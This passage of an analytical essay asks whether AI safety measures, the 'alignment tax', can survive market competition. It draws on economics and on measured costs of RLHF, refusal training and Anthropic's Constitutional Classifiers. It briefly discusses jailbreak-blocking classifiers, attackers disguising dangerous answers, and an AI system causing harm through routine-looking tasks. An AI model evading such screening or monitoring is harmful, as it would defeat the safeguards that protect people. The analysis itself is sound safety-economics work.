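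That protection could fade quickly in a growing market if existing customers' usage stayed flat. Weekly usage in Lisk's data roughly tripled in six months, so the original customers would then account for only a third of it by the end. But existing customers often use more as well. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, cites OpenAI's report that firms already using ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025 generated about four times as many output tokens by the following March. A developer that keeps its customers can therefore grow substantially without winning new ones.

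Customers who already use several models could shift work between them more easily. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. But most of these firms still gave more than 90% of their work to a single model, which the researchers took as a sign of experimentation. Nearly all the widely used models in the data were OpenAI's, so the figures are better evidence about switching between models than between developers.

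Customers' loyalty to a developer has limits. On OpenRouter, the leading model usually held first place for only a few months. None of the ten most used models in December 2025 had been on the market in February. xAI's fast, cheap coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, took a substantial share from Google and Anthropic after its release. Customers will leave for a much better or much cheaper model, so a safety method that seriously weakens a model is a bigger commercial risk than one that adds 1% to its price.

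### Do developers compete over one per cent?

Developers competing over tiny price differences would probably adjust their prices often. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models changed price in only 1.8% of weeks, compared with 5.5% for open models. Weighted by usage, the figures were 0.9% and 10.5%. New closed models often arrived at the same price as the ones they replaced.

Subscriptions make a small price difference even harder to notice. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* explains that profit-maximising sellers typically avoid a flat price per token. Anthropic's plans, for example, range from $20 to $200 a month. One per cent of the cheapest plan is 20 cents. A developer would probably absorb that rather than charge $20.20, and few customers would compare rival plans closely enough to notice.

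Anthropic has absorbed a much larger cost than this. Peterson reports that 47% of its 2025 revenue came through cloud marketplaces, which kept about 16% of those sales, or 7.6% of Anthropic's total revenue. These fees buy access to customers, so they are not a tax in the same sense as a safety check. Anthropic also had operating losses of more than $8 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, so its investors ultimately covered the cost.

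Competition also seems to be getting tougher. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. A market with n equal firms scores 10,000/n, so the drop is like going from about two equal firms to about five. Du also identifies May 2024 as the point when competition replaced technology as the main force speeding up price falls, though the statistical test behind that date can show only that the trend changed, not why. Peterson adds that many of Anthropic's large customers reportedly have no long-term contracts, so they can leave if a rival gives them a good enough reason.

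### Why do closed models keep customers at six times the price?

Many customers already pay much more for closed models than they would for open ones. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens used on OpenRouter and more than 95% of the revenue, although they cost six times as much on average. Demirer and colleagues compared models with the same score on an index of standard tests and found that open models cost 87–90% less. A 2026 version of the work, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, also puts the gap at about 90%. Customers' willingness to pay several times as much may suggest, but does not establish, that they would hardly notice a 1% difference.

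Customers who pay six times as much for a closed model as for an open one may be paying for quality, so the price gap is no evidence that they would stay with a developer that charges slightly more than an equally good rival. Suppose a programmer's time is worth $60 an hour, and a closed model that costs $6 for a task saves ten minutes compared with an open model that costs $1. The programmer pays $5 more and saves $10 worth of time. If a second closed model saves the same ten minutes for $5.94, the programmer can switch to it without giving anything up.

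Better models tend to have both higher prices and more users, so comparing prices and usage across models of different quality makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. When Demirer and colleagues made that comparison, they got an elasticity of −0.55. When they compared hosts of the same model instead, it roughly doubled to −1.08, and further adjustments brought it to −1.11.

Nagle and Yue tried to address this by looking for cases where an open model was cheaper and scored better on the tests. Users often chose the closed model anyway. If they had all switched in these cases, average prices would have fallen by more than 70%. This is better evidence that price and test scores alone don't determine which model users choose. But Nagle and Yue could not tell whether users stayed because of switching costs, trust in a brand, reluctance to use foreign models or some quality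 that the tests don't measure. Trust in established developers, for instance, would protect a closed model against an unfamiliar open one but not necessarily against another well-known closed model.

### Does scarce computing capacity protect the more expensive firm?

A cheaper developer can only take customers it has the computers to serve. Demirer and colleagues saw a faint sign of limited capacity: hosts of open models tended to run slightly slower when they served more tokens, though the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Peterson also considers whether a shortage of computing is holding back sales to customers willing to pay. If so, a developer would have little reason to undercut its rivals by 1%, because it could not serve the customers it gained. Scarce computing could plausibly soften price competition, but neither source measures how much it has raised prices.

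A shortage of computing power makes customers less likely to leave, but it also makes safety methods that use computing power more expensive. Suppose a developer can produce 100 batches of answers a day. Its computers cost $100 a day to run, and it sells each batch for $1.50, so it makes $50. If it can easily rent more computers, a safety check that uses 1% more computing power costs it $1 a day, or 2% of its profit. If it can't, the check reduces its output to about 99 batches, and the developer loses about $1.50 in sales, or 3% of its profit.

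A surplus of computers would have the opposite effects. Peterson cites reports that Anthropic has infrastructure obligations of at least $518 billion over about a decade, and must pay about 80% of that whether or not it uses the capacity. If demand fell short, a developer in this position would have a strong reason to cut prices, because almost any sale would be better than leaving computers idle. Price competition could then become much fiercer, but the safety check would also become very cheap, because it could run on idle computers that the developer had already paid for.

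## Must a developer cut every avoidable cost to survive?

A developer whose customers are slow to leave can pay for a 1% safety check out of its margin, but it will earn less than it could. The strict claim holds only if those lower earnings eventually drive the developer out of business, because otherwise an owner who wants the check can keep paying for it. Economists call the idea that competition removes such firms the market selection hypothesis. They have argued about it since the early 1950s and have measured how much inefficiency persists in real industries.

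### Is a profit enough, or must it be the largest possible?

Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that owners can't maximise profit even if they want to, because nobody knows in advance what a decision will earn. If one option has a higher average payoff and another is less likely to end in a heavy loss, neither is the one that "maximises profit". Alchian therefore looked at results instead of motives. Firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, whatever their owners intended.

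He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. Soon only the cars on that road would still be moving, although no driver had planned it. Similarly, if wages rise, firms that happen to employ fewer workers per machine are more likely to survive, so the average firm ends up using less labour even if no employer has changed anything. This helps defenders of the strict claim, because an industry could become less safe without any developer deciding to drop a safety method.

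But Alchian's condition for survival is weak. He insisted that a firm needs only "positive profits", and complained that people confused this with maximum profits. Suppose a developer charges $1.10 for a batch of answers that costs $1.01 to produce with a safety check. It makes nine cents, while a rival that skips the check makes ten, and both meet Alchian's condition. The safer firm fails only if the price drops below $1.01, though a rival with lower costs may push it that low.

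Alchian also compared firms with their actual rivals, not perfect ones. He pointed out that the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is loafing. If every other AI developer wastes 10% of its budget, a developer that spends 1% on safety and wastes 9% is level with them.

Luck can keep a firm alive for a long time too. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the two players are tied again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if they left the game to their heirs, about a dozen would remain after a thousand years. A firm's long life is therefore poor evidence that it used the cheapest methods.

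Owners who can't work out the best choice tend to copy successful firms, including habits that had nothing to do with the success. Such copying could spread a safety method as easily as a shortcut. For example, if the leading developer tests its models for dangerous abilities before release, others may do the same without knowing whether the tests are profitable.

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a firm prospers when its decisions happen to match those of a well-informed profit maximiser, whatever the real reasons for them. Otherwise it loses resources and can survive "only by the addition of resources from outside". *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a journal issue on this kind of theory, notes that Alchian expected selection to produce only relatively better firms, whereas Friedman expected optimal ones.

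Friedman wanted to justify economists' habit of treating firms as if they maximised profit, and for that his conclusion only has to be roughly right. An economist who predicts how a tax on steel will affect car prices gets nearly the same answer whether car makers waste nothing or waste 1%. The strict claim is true only if wasting that 1% drives a firm out of business, which is far more than Friedman had to show.

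Stephen Enke came closer to the strict claim in 1951. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes his view that active competition leaves only firms that have optimised "almost or completely". The word "almost" allows a small tax, but Enke didn't say how small it must be.

### Winter's objections

Friedman offered no model of how selection works. The economist Sidney Winter built several for his doctoral dissertation, finished in 1964. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), he recalls that Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman hadn't mentioned. Winter's encyclopedia entry *Competition and Selection* (2008) treats the claim that a firm must maximise profit to survive as an informal summary of a group of theorems, all of which need strong assumptions.

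One such assumption is that the same way of running a firm is the most profitable in all market conditions. Winter and his co-author Richard Nelson pointed out that the most profitable way may change with conditions. A developer with a thorough safety check might fall behind when computing is scarce and catch up when it has idle computers. This objection doesn't apply to a check that always costs a cent, because a developer using it always earns a cent less than an otherwise identical rival. But real rivals differ in other ways, and if these differences matter more in some years than others, the extra cent may never decide which firm fails.

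Winter also doubted that firms could easily copy success. If a firm earns high profits by accident, its rivals may not be able to tell what to imitate. And he argued that firms that do worse face little pressure when competition is weak.

A further objection is that large companies make many decisions by routine. Winter draws on research at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in the 1950s and 1960s, which found that such firms set everyday prices, outputs and inputs by standard procedures, without comparing the alternatives each time. He accepts that this may be sensible, because senior managers have more important things to do. A 1% safety check could last for years in such a procedure simply because nobody with the power to remove it has looked at it, though an unsafe procedure could last just as long.

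*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) provides the best theoretical support for the strict claim. In its main model, firms can't borrow or sell shares, so they grow only by reinvesting their earnings. If two owners are equally patient but one's firm consistently earns a higher return on each dollar it invests, the other firm's share of the industry's capital shrinks towards zero. Even a tiny gap in returns has this effect if it persists for long enough.

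However, the result changes if the safer firm's owner is more patient. Let β be the value an owner places today on a dollar in the next period, and let R be the revenue a firm gets for each dollar it spends on production. Blume and Easley show that an owner whose β × R stays below a rival's eventually loses out. If both firms charge a price P, and their unit costs are $1.01 with the safety check and $1.00 without it, the safer firm wins when:

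β(safer) × P ÷ 1.01 > β(rival) × P ÷ 1.00

The price cancels out, so the safer firm's owner only has to value the future slightly over 1% more than the rival's owner does. If the rival's owner values next period's dollar at 95 cents today, the safer firm's owner must value it at about 96 cents. In practice, a more patient owner takes less money out of the business. At a price of $1.10, the two firms grow equally fast if the rival pays out about 1.1 cents per batch and the safer firm pays out nothing.

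Patience can't offset a large tax in this way. If the rival's owner values next period's dollar at 95 cents today, the safer firm's owner would have to value it at more than $1.14 to offset a 20% tax, which means preferring to be paid later. The largest tax that patience can offset in this case is about 5%. So even in the model that comes closest to supporting the strict claim, a firm can survive a small tax, though not a large one, if its owner wants to take out less than the rival's owner does.

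Maximising profit can also be a poor way to survive. Blume and Easley describe work by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner on firms whose profits are partly random. A firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends keeps only a limited reserve, so a long enough run of losses eventually bankrupts it. An owner who wanted the firm to last would keep more money in it and accept a lower expected payout.

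Schaffer argues in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a firm with market power can improve its chances of outlasting a rival by doing something that hurts both but hurts the rival more. Suppose two developers each make $10 million, and one starts a price war that costs it $1 million and its rival $3 million. It earns less than before but is now ahead, by $9 million to $7 million. Maximising profit is therefore not always the best way to survive. This doesn't necessarily favour safety, because a rich but careless developer could use the same tactic to outlast a safer one.

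### How inefficient are the firms that survive?

Real industries contain much larger cost differences than 1%. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, reviews research on total factor productivity, which is a firm's output divided by a weighted combination of its labour, capital and materials. In his own study of narrowly defined US manufacturing industries, he compared plants at the 90th and 10th percentiles of productivity. The average gap was 0.651 in natural logarithms, which means the more productive plant made about 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs.

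The gap varies across industries, with a standard deviation of 0.173, so an industry one standard deviation above the average has a ratio of about 2.3. Syverson also cites a study of China and India that found average ratios above 5.

These figures give a rough idea of how much a tax would matter. Suppose the logarithm of productivity in an industry follows a bell curve, with Syverson's average gap. The table shows where the median plant would rank if it alone took on an extra cost.

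| Extra cost | New position of a plant that started at the 50th percentile |
|---|---|
| 1% | 48th percentile |
| 5% | 42nd percentile |
| 10% | 35th percentile |
| 20% | 24th percentile |
| 50% | 6th percentile |

A plant that adds 1% to its costs falls behind very few of its rivals, but one that adds 20% falls behind about half of the plants it used to beat.

Part of the measured gap may not be real inefficiency, though. Productivity here means the output that measured inputs don't explain, so a plant with better workers can look more efficient than it is. Most data also record revenue instead of physical output, so a plant that can charge high prices looks productive too. But studies that count physical output tend to find even more variation, because efficient plants often charge less.

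The 1.92 figure also depends on how the Census Bureau corrects unusual answers and fills in missing ones. Rotemberg and White (2021), in *Plant-to-Table(s and Figures)*, compared the standard US Census data with the plants' original reports and found substantially more variation in the original reports. Some of the extra variation could be reporting error, so the higher figure isn't necessarily more accurate.

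The gaps also shrink over time. Syverson reports that about 60–80% of a plant's productivity advantage or disadvantage typically remains a year later. At that rate, a plant that started at the 90th percentile would still be 5–24% more productive after five years than one that started at the 10th. That gap is well above a 1% tax, but the cost of a fixed-cost safety check wouldn't shrink over time.

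More productive firms are still more likely to survive in these industries. Syverson calls this a robust finding in almost any country, period or industry. The evidence therefore shows that competition can penalise high costs for decades and still leave many high-cost firms in business at any given time, as the graded claim predicts.

Differences in management partly explain why these firms don't just copy the best ones. *What Drives Differences in Management?* (Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 32,000 US manufacturing plants and found that management practices accounted for about a fifth of the spread in productivity. About 40% of the variation in those practices was between plants belonging to the same firm. If companies often fail to bring their own plants up to the standard of their best one, it's hard to believe that competition forces them to remove every 1% cost.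 But competition was also one of the four main influences on management that the paper identified, so it does push firms in that direction.

Distance sometimes protects an inefficient firm. Syverson (2004) gives the example of manufactured ice, which is much the same everywhere but expensive to transport. An AI developer can't rely on this, since its rivals can send answers anywhere at almost no cost. It would need other protection, such as its customers' reluctance to rebuild their software around a new model.

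An early start may help too. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes models by Glenn Carroll and Richard Harrison in which competition between organisations took a very long time to settle. In many cases, a weaker strategy survived because it gained a sufficient foothold early. A safety method adopted by the first successful developers could last for the same reason.

### Do firms cut pollution control and safety when competition is close?

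A plant can be inefficient because its managers don't know how to do better, whereas a developer using a safety method knows about the cost and could remove it. Pollution control and safety spending in other industries are therefore closer comparisons, as long as the firm takes on the cost alone. If the law makes every rival pay too, the firm is at no competitive disadvantage, and its survival isn't evidence against the strict claim.

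*Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues, 1995) reviewed the research on whether pollution rules had harmed American manufacturers. It found little evidence of a large effect on trade or on where companies built plants. Most estimates were small, statistically uncertain or sensitive to the method. One reason was that compliance made up only about 2% of total production costs on average, although the share was considerably higher in some industries, such as chemicals and oil refining.

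Federal rules also applied to rivals within the United States, so most of this evidence doesn't test the strict claim. Competition with foreign firms is a closer test, but other rich countries had similar rules, which made the real cost difference smaller than 2%. The review's remarks about poorer countries are more useful because they describe companies choosing to pay an avoidable cost. Multinational companies were reluctant to build plants there with outdated pollution controls, even where local law allowed it, although fear of another disaster like the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India may have given them a selfish reason.

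*The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Greenstone, List and Syverson, 2012) offers a better comparison. American law imposes stricter rules on counties with dirtier air, so a plant may face costs that a rival in the next county avoids. Using nearly 1.2 million plant observations from 1972 to 1993, the study found that stricter rules reduced productivity by about 2.6% among the polluting plants that survived. The estimate rose to 4.8% after correcting for price changes, falling output and the plants that had closed. Many plants evidently survived with a cost disadvantage larger than 1%. But they could not legally avoid the cost, so the study doesn't show whether their owners would have kept paying it by choice.

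*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied about 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private stations in New York State. When owners can choose where to have their cars tested, a station that fails a car may lose the customer. It can keep the customer by passing the car illegally, which leaves the public to breathe the pollution. The law forbids this everywhere, but enforcement is imperfect, so an honest station bears much of the cost of honesty alone.

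Stations with more rivals nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates, perhaps because they were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. The state limited what stations could charge, so they couldn't easily compete on price, and some new stations seem to have used leniency to attract business. Rivals weren't randomly assigned to stations, but the evidence on lost customers makes it more plausible that competition caused the leniency.

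This is strong evidence that competition can erode safety without anyone changing the law. But the tax was large for each car that failed, because the station could lose all of that customer's business. A developer faces a similar risk when its model refuses a request that a rival's model will fulfill. A check that runs in the background and adds 1% to the cost of an answer is much less likely to drive customers away.

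Airlines must meet legal safety standards but can spend more on safety than the law requires. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines, especially the smaller ones, tended to have more accidents and other safety incidents afterwards. This could mean that airlines short of money spend less on maintenance and training, or that bad managers cause both losses and accidents.

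If money is the cause, the finding favours the graded claim. The airlines Rose studied didn't give up safety as soon as they had competitors, and the more profitable ones had fewer accidents. Competition increased sharply after the United States stopped controlling fares in 1978, yet accident rates kept falling. Federal safety rules stayed in force, however, and aircraft were improving, so the fall doesn't prove that competition was harmless.

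### Which AI developers have money to spare?

Millidge doubted that the market for advanced AI would be efficient enough for a small alignment tax to hurt a developer. In early 2023, he expected Google and the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership to settle into a comfortable oligopoly. He took it as a sign of slack that OpenAI had probably held GPT-4 back for months and that Google had many unreleased models.

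Millidge's forecast of a comfortable oligopoly looks doubtful now, given the fall in market concentration that Du measured. But he could be right about small taxes even without an oligopoly. American manufacturing industries often have many competing plants, and cost differences of tens of per cent still persist among them.

AI developers also differ greatly in how much they can afford. Google, Microsoft and Meta have profitable businesses outside AI that could cover a safety cost for years. Meta has long funded Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division, which lost about $16 billion in 2023, or roughly 12% of the company's revenue that year. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, holds a majority of the votes, so other shareholders could complain or sell their shares but couldn't stop him.

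Zuckerberg presumably expected the investment to pay off eventually, so the company wasn't accepting a permanent loss. Founder control also protects whatever the founder cares about, which may not be safety. But a company that can survive a loss of 12% of revenue for a year can survive a safety check that costs 1%, so competition doesn't force it to drop the check.

### Does a company's legal form protect safety spending?

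Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and so is OpenAI's main operating company. Under Delaware law, their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This makes it harder for shareholders to sue directors for spending money on safety instead of maximising profit.

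The law mostly permits directors to strike the balance rather than forcing them to. Members of the public can't sue to enforce it, and in general only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares can. If the tax is small, the legal form probably changes little, because directors of ordinary companies already have wide freedom to spend money on things they think will help in the long run. It could matter more if safety required a large sacrifice, such as giving up a profitable product.

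A public benefit corporation can give up that status. Elon Musk's xAI started as one in Nevada and dropped the status in 2024. Anthropic has added another safeguard, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without its consent.

Formal control may also be weaker in practice than on paper. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. He was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. A board with no legal duty to investors still needs staff and funding.

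### Can investors force the cut?

Developers that lose money have no profits from which to pay for safety. By Alchian's test they should already be disappearing, but outside resources keep them going, which is Friedman's exception. The investors who provide those resources could refuse to fund a safety method that rivals do without. This is probably the best reply to the argument from slack, because a developer can lose its independence long before its customers leave.

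In one version of the model in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, all investors predict profits correctly. Selection is then immediate, because a firm that doesn't maximise profit never gets the investment it needs to open. But this result depends on investors agreeing about the future. When they disagree, some may fund a firm that others consider wasteful, and the firm can continue for as long as those investors have money.

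Blume and Easley found that investors with mistaken beliefs do not necessarily go broke in the long run. Over-optimistic investors can push share prices so high that better-informed people prefer to spend their money now instead of investing it, and so end up with a smaller share of the wealth. An investor who wrongly believes that safety will be profitable could therefore keep a careful developer going indefinitely, and one who underestimates the danger could do the same for a reckless developer.

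Peterson's figures for Anthropic suggest how much a safety tax would matter to its investors. An operating loss of about $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion implies costs of about $12.6 billion. A safety tax that raised all those costs by 1% would increase the loss by about $126 million, or 1.6%. A 20% tax would increase it by about $2.5 billion, or 31%.

Suppose a developer with that loss had $16 billion in the bank, enough for two years. The 1% tax would make the money run out about 11 days sooner, and the 20% tax almost six months sooner. Investors generally can't take back money they've already put in, but they can refuse to provide more. A developer that has to ask for money six months early is in a much weaker position than one that has to ask 11 days early.

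A small tax could still put investors off if it made them expect a larger loss later. For example, they might accept a check that costs 1% but worry that the same commitment to safety would one day delay an important release. They might also see the check as evidence that the managers would put other goals ahead of profit when more money was at stake. In either case, cutting the cost to 0.1% might not reassure investors, because they would be reacting to what they expect the developer to do next.

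## Does making a model safer cost anything, or does it sell?

So far we have assumed, for convenience, that the safety check costs 1%. Researchers have measured how several real safety methods affect model performance, and their results range from the loss of half a model's reasoning ability to a clear gain in usefulness. The methods differ a lot, and so do the baselines, so safety training can look like an improvement or a loss depending on which model researchers compare against.

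### What did early alignment training cost?

OpenAI trained InstructGPT by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the first model then learns to write answers that the second scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that this stage took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing. A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. GPT-3's original training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so this stage added about 1.6%. Leike's estimate of 5–20% was higher because he also counted staff and raters.

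As Leike noted, the training also made the model worse on some tests, and mixing in original training data recovered most of the loss. InstructGPT then beat GPT-3 at common-sense sentence completion but still trailed it on two tests of reading comprehension and on French-to-English translation. A simpler remedy, which limits how much training can change the model, never fully restored the reading scores.

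These losses mattered little to the people using the model. On the kinds of prompts OpenAI's customers submitted, raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A developer that skipped this training to save 1.6% of its computing would have had a much worse product. Ouyang and colleagues still took the graded claim seriously, warning that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption".

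Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) ran a similar experiment on models of many sizes in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The small models had "severe" alignment taxes, with lower scores on a wide range of tests. But models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than the same models without this training when test questions came without worked examples, and about as well when they came with a few. Testing only small models would therefore have wrongly suggested that alignment training makes large models less capable too. The training also improved the programming of models that already specialised in code.

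Both teams compared a trained model with a raw one, but a less careful competitor would sell a model trained to be helpful, without the training that makes it harmless. Anthropic found that these two aims can conflict. Its raters judged helpfulness in ordinary conversations, and separately tried to provoke harmful answers. A scoring model trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, because the most helpful reply to someone planning a bank robbery is also harmful. Larger scoring models handled a mixture of the two better.

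Suppose customers would rate a raw model at 50 out of 100, a helpful one at 80, and one that is both helpful and harmless at 78. Alignment training has gained the last model 28 points over the raw one, but it would still rate two points below a competitor's model that is only helpful, and under competition that two-point loss matters most. InstructGPT avoided most of this loss because OpenAI hadn't trained it to refuse harmful requests. It usually followed them, and when users told it to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

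### How much reasoning ability does safety training remove?

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made a comparison closer to the one that matters under competition. They took s1.1-32B, an openly available model that other researchers had trained to work through hard problems step by step, and trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. In one set of refusals, DirectRefusal, the model declines almost at once, while in the other, SafeChain, it reasons at length first. They then tested its accuracy in maths and science and counted how many of 1,000 new harmful questions got a harmful answer.

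| Version of the model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful questions that drew a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal removed nearly all the harmful answers, but it also cut the model's accuracy by about half and left it worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and reduced accuracy by about 11%. The safety training took 10 minutes in one case and 15 in the other on eight processors, so the development tax was close to zero even where the performance tax was severe.

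Losing capability didn't guarantee a safer model, either. When Huang and colleagues applied SafeChain to another model, LIMO32B, its accuracy on a science test fell by eight points and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. A DeepSeek model lost only one point on the same test, but it still gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time, down from 50.7%. The researchers suspect that it lost so little accuracy because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain data, so the text resembled what the model already produced.

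The safety training was crude. The models went through the same 1,000 examples five times with no reasoning problems mixed in, although OpenAI had shown three years earlier that mixing in other data helps. Some of the questions treated as harmful were also trivial, such as a request for a Spanish swear word. The results show that careless safety training can greatly reduce a model's capabilities, but they are a poor guide to how much capability a well-funded developer would have to give up.

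Other researchers have since tried to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several attempts, such as safety training that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. Another method, averaging a model's parameters from before and after alignment training, did best in an earlier comparison described in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). The survey concludes that such methods shrink the tax but leave a slight loss. It also defines the tax as something that "inevitably" happens, which rules out by definition any method that avoids it. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which proposes a method meant to preserve general ability, has a better definition, in which the tax is the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training and is zero if the score stays the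 same or rises.

Why would some safety training damage a model's abilities and other training leave them alone? Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, gives a geometric answer. The theory assumes that a model represents concepts as directions in a space with many dimensions. If pushing the model towards safety also moves it along the directions it uses for some ability, then that ability changes too. Young measures the overlap by the squared projection of the safety direction onto the ability's directions. For an angle θ between them, this is:

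tax rate = cos²θ

The rate is 1 when the safety direction lies entirely within the ability's directions and 0 when it is at right angles to them. At 60° it is 0.25, and at 84° about 0.01. These numbers measure overlap and can't be converted directly into lost sales, but they may explain why the strict and graded claims differ so much in practice. An exact right angle, which a tax of exactly zero requires, would be a remarkable coincidence, but any angle near 90° makes the tax very small.

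### How did one safeguard get so much cheaper?

A developer can also leave the model as it is and put a filter around it. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are smaller AI models that screen conversations for dangerous material, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are trained on artificial examples based on a written set of rules, and are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

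The version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000. According to Anthropic's announcement, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the rise in refusals was too small to distinguish from chance. An earlier prototype refused so many harmless questions and used so much computing that Anthropic doubted it would be practical to deploy.

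A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a system that needs much less compute. To catch attackers who disguised dangerous answers, the team first built a classifier that reads each answer together with the question, which took 50% more compute than the previous system. They then had a small model screen every conversation and pass only suspicious ones to a larger model. Finally, they replaced the small model with a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the main model already produces while writing its answer. Together, the screening and the probe cut the compute needed by that first classifier by a factor of more than 40.

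Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed. The system refused 0.05% of harmless requests. The 1% isn't perfectly comparable with the earlier 23.7%, because it is for Claude Opus 4, which takes more computation to run than the model in the earlier tests, so the same filter adds a smaller percentage. But the figures are at least consistent, since a 50% rise followed by a 40-fold cut would take 23.7% down to about 0.9%.

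The cheaper system also seems to be safer. In about 198,000 attempts to break it, Anthropic's testers found one serious weakness. These are the company's own measurements, and they cover a narrow range of dangers. Still, this is a real safety method whose tax fell from a serious expense to roughly the size of the imaginary check.

A developer that charges $1.50 for a batch of answers that costs $1.00 to produce would have lost about 47% of its profit to the first version and would lose 2% to the later one. Cunningham and colleagues write that the first version's costs and refusals had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. If the strict claim that any tax loses under competition were right, the later version's 1% tax would still have limited it.

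### Can developers save expensive methods for the riskiest tasks?

A 2026 proposal would make even very expensive safety methods affordable by using them rarely. Few tasks could lead to a catastrophe, whereas the usual objection to costly methods assumes that developers would use them on every task. By the formula used for Leike's extra answers, a method ten times as expensive as normal processing adds 9% to the total cost if developers use it on 1% of tasks. A method a hundred times as expensive, used on one task in a thousand, adds 9.9%. The extra money could pay for more checks on each action, or for a separate model that developers have tested more thoroughly.

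Both cost and safety depend on how well a developer can identify the risky tasks. Suppose 1% of tasks are risky, and a sorting system catches them all but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. Nearly 6% of tasks then get the expensive treatment, and a method ten times as expensive adds about 54% to the total cost instead of 9%. Missing risky tasks is worse, because spending more on the other tasks doesn't make the missed ones safer. An AI system trying to cause harm might also do so through tasks that look routine.

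Screening itself costs money. In the two-stage version of Anthropic's classifiers, the first model cost about a third as much per conversation as the second, and about 10% of conversations went on to the second. If the second model costs $1 per conversation, then for every 100 conversations the developer spends $33 on the first model and $10 on the second, so screening takes about 77% of the money. The probe made such a difference because it removed most of the screening expense.

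The proposal's other suggestion is to arrange the work so that few tasks are dangerous. Companies already do this with money, by giving a few trusted employees access to the bank account and making everyone else send them requests. A developer could let only a small, expensive and well-tested system change the code that trains its next model. The developer then wouldn't have to guess which of a million ordinary tasks might be dangerous.

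### Can an alignment tax be negative?

AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, argues that the best alignment tax is negative rather than zero. *The case for a negative alignment tax* describes methods that make a system more capable because they make it more aligned. If such a method also removed the danger, even a company that cared nothing about safety would have to adopt it to keep up with competitors.

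AE Studio's main example is RLHF, which researchers developed as an alignment technique. The leading developers all use it, presumably because it makes their products better and not because they all worry about human extinction. In *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes*, Millidge also uses RLHF as his example of a restriction that makes a system worth paying for, arguing that language models without this kind of training are close to useless for most paid work.

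Readers of AE Studio's essay objected that a technique can be useful without making safety free. One pointed out that developers could tell RLHF raters to reward helpfulness and ignore harm. The model would probably be no less capable, and some customers would like it more, since refusals are a common complaint. AE Studio replied that refusals are a small part of what RLHF changes. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a rival can drop the refusals and keep the other changes.

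Another reader argued that alignment work can make AI more useful on average even if safe advanced AI is still harder to build than dangerous advanced AI. Suppose there are ten alignment techniques, and a system is safe only if it has them all. Nine of them each make the product 2% more valuable, and the tenth makes it 5% less valuable. Alignment work as a whole is profitable, and every developer will use the nine. But a developer that also uses the tenth to make its system safe is 5% worse off than a rival that doesn't. AE Studio accepted that useful alignment techniques don't necessarily make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI, and said it was looking for techniques whose safety and usefulness can't be separated.

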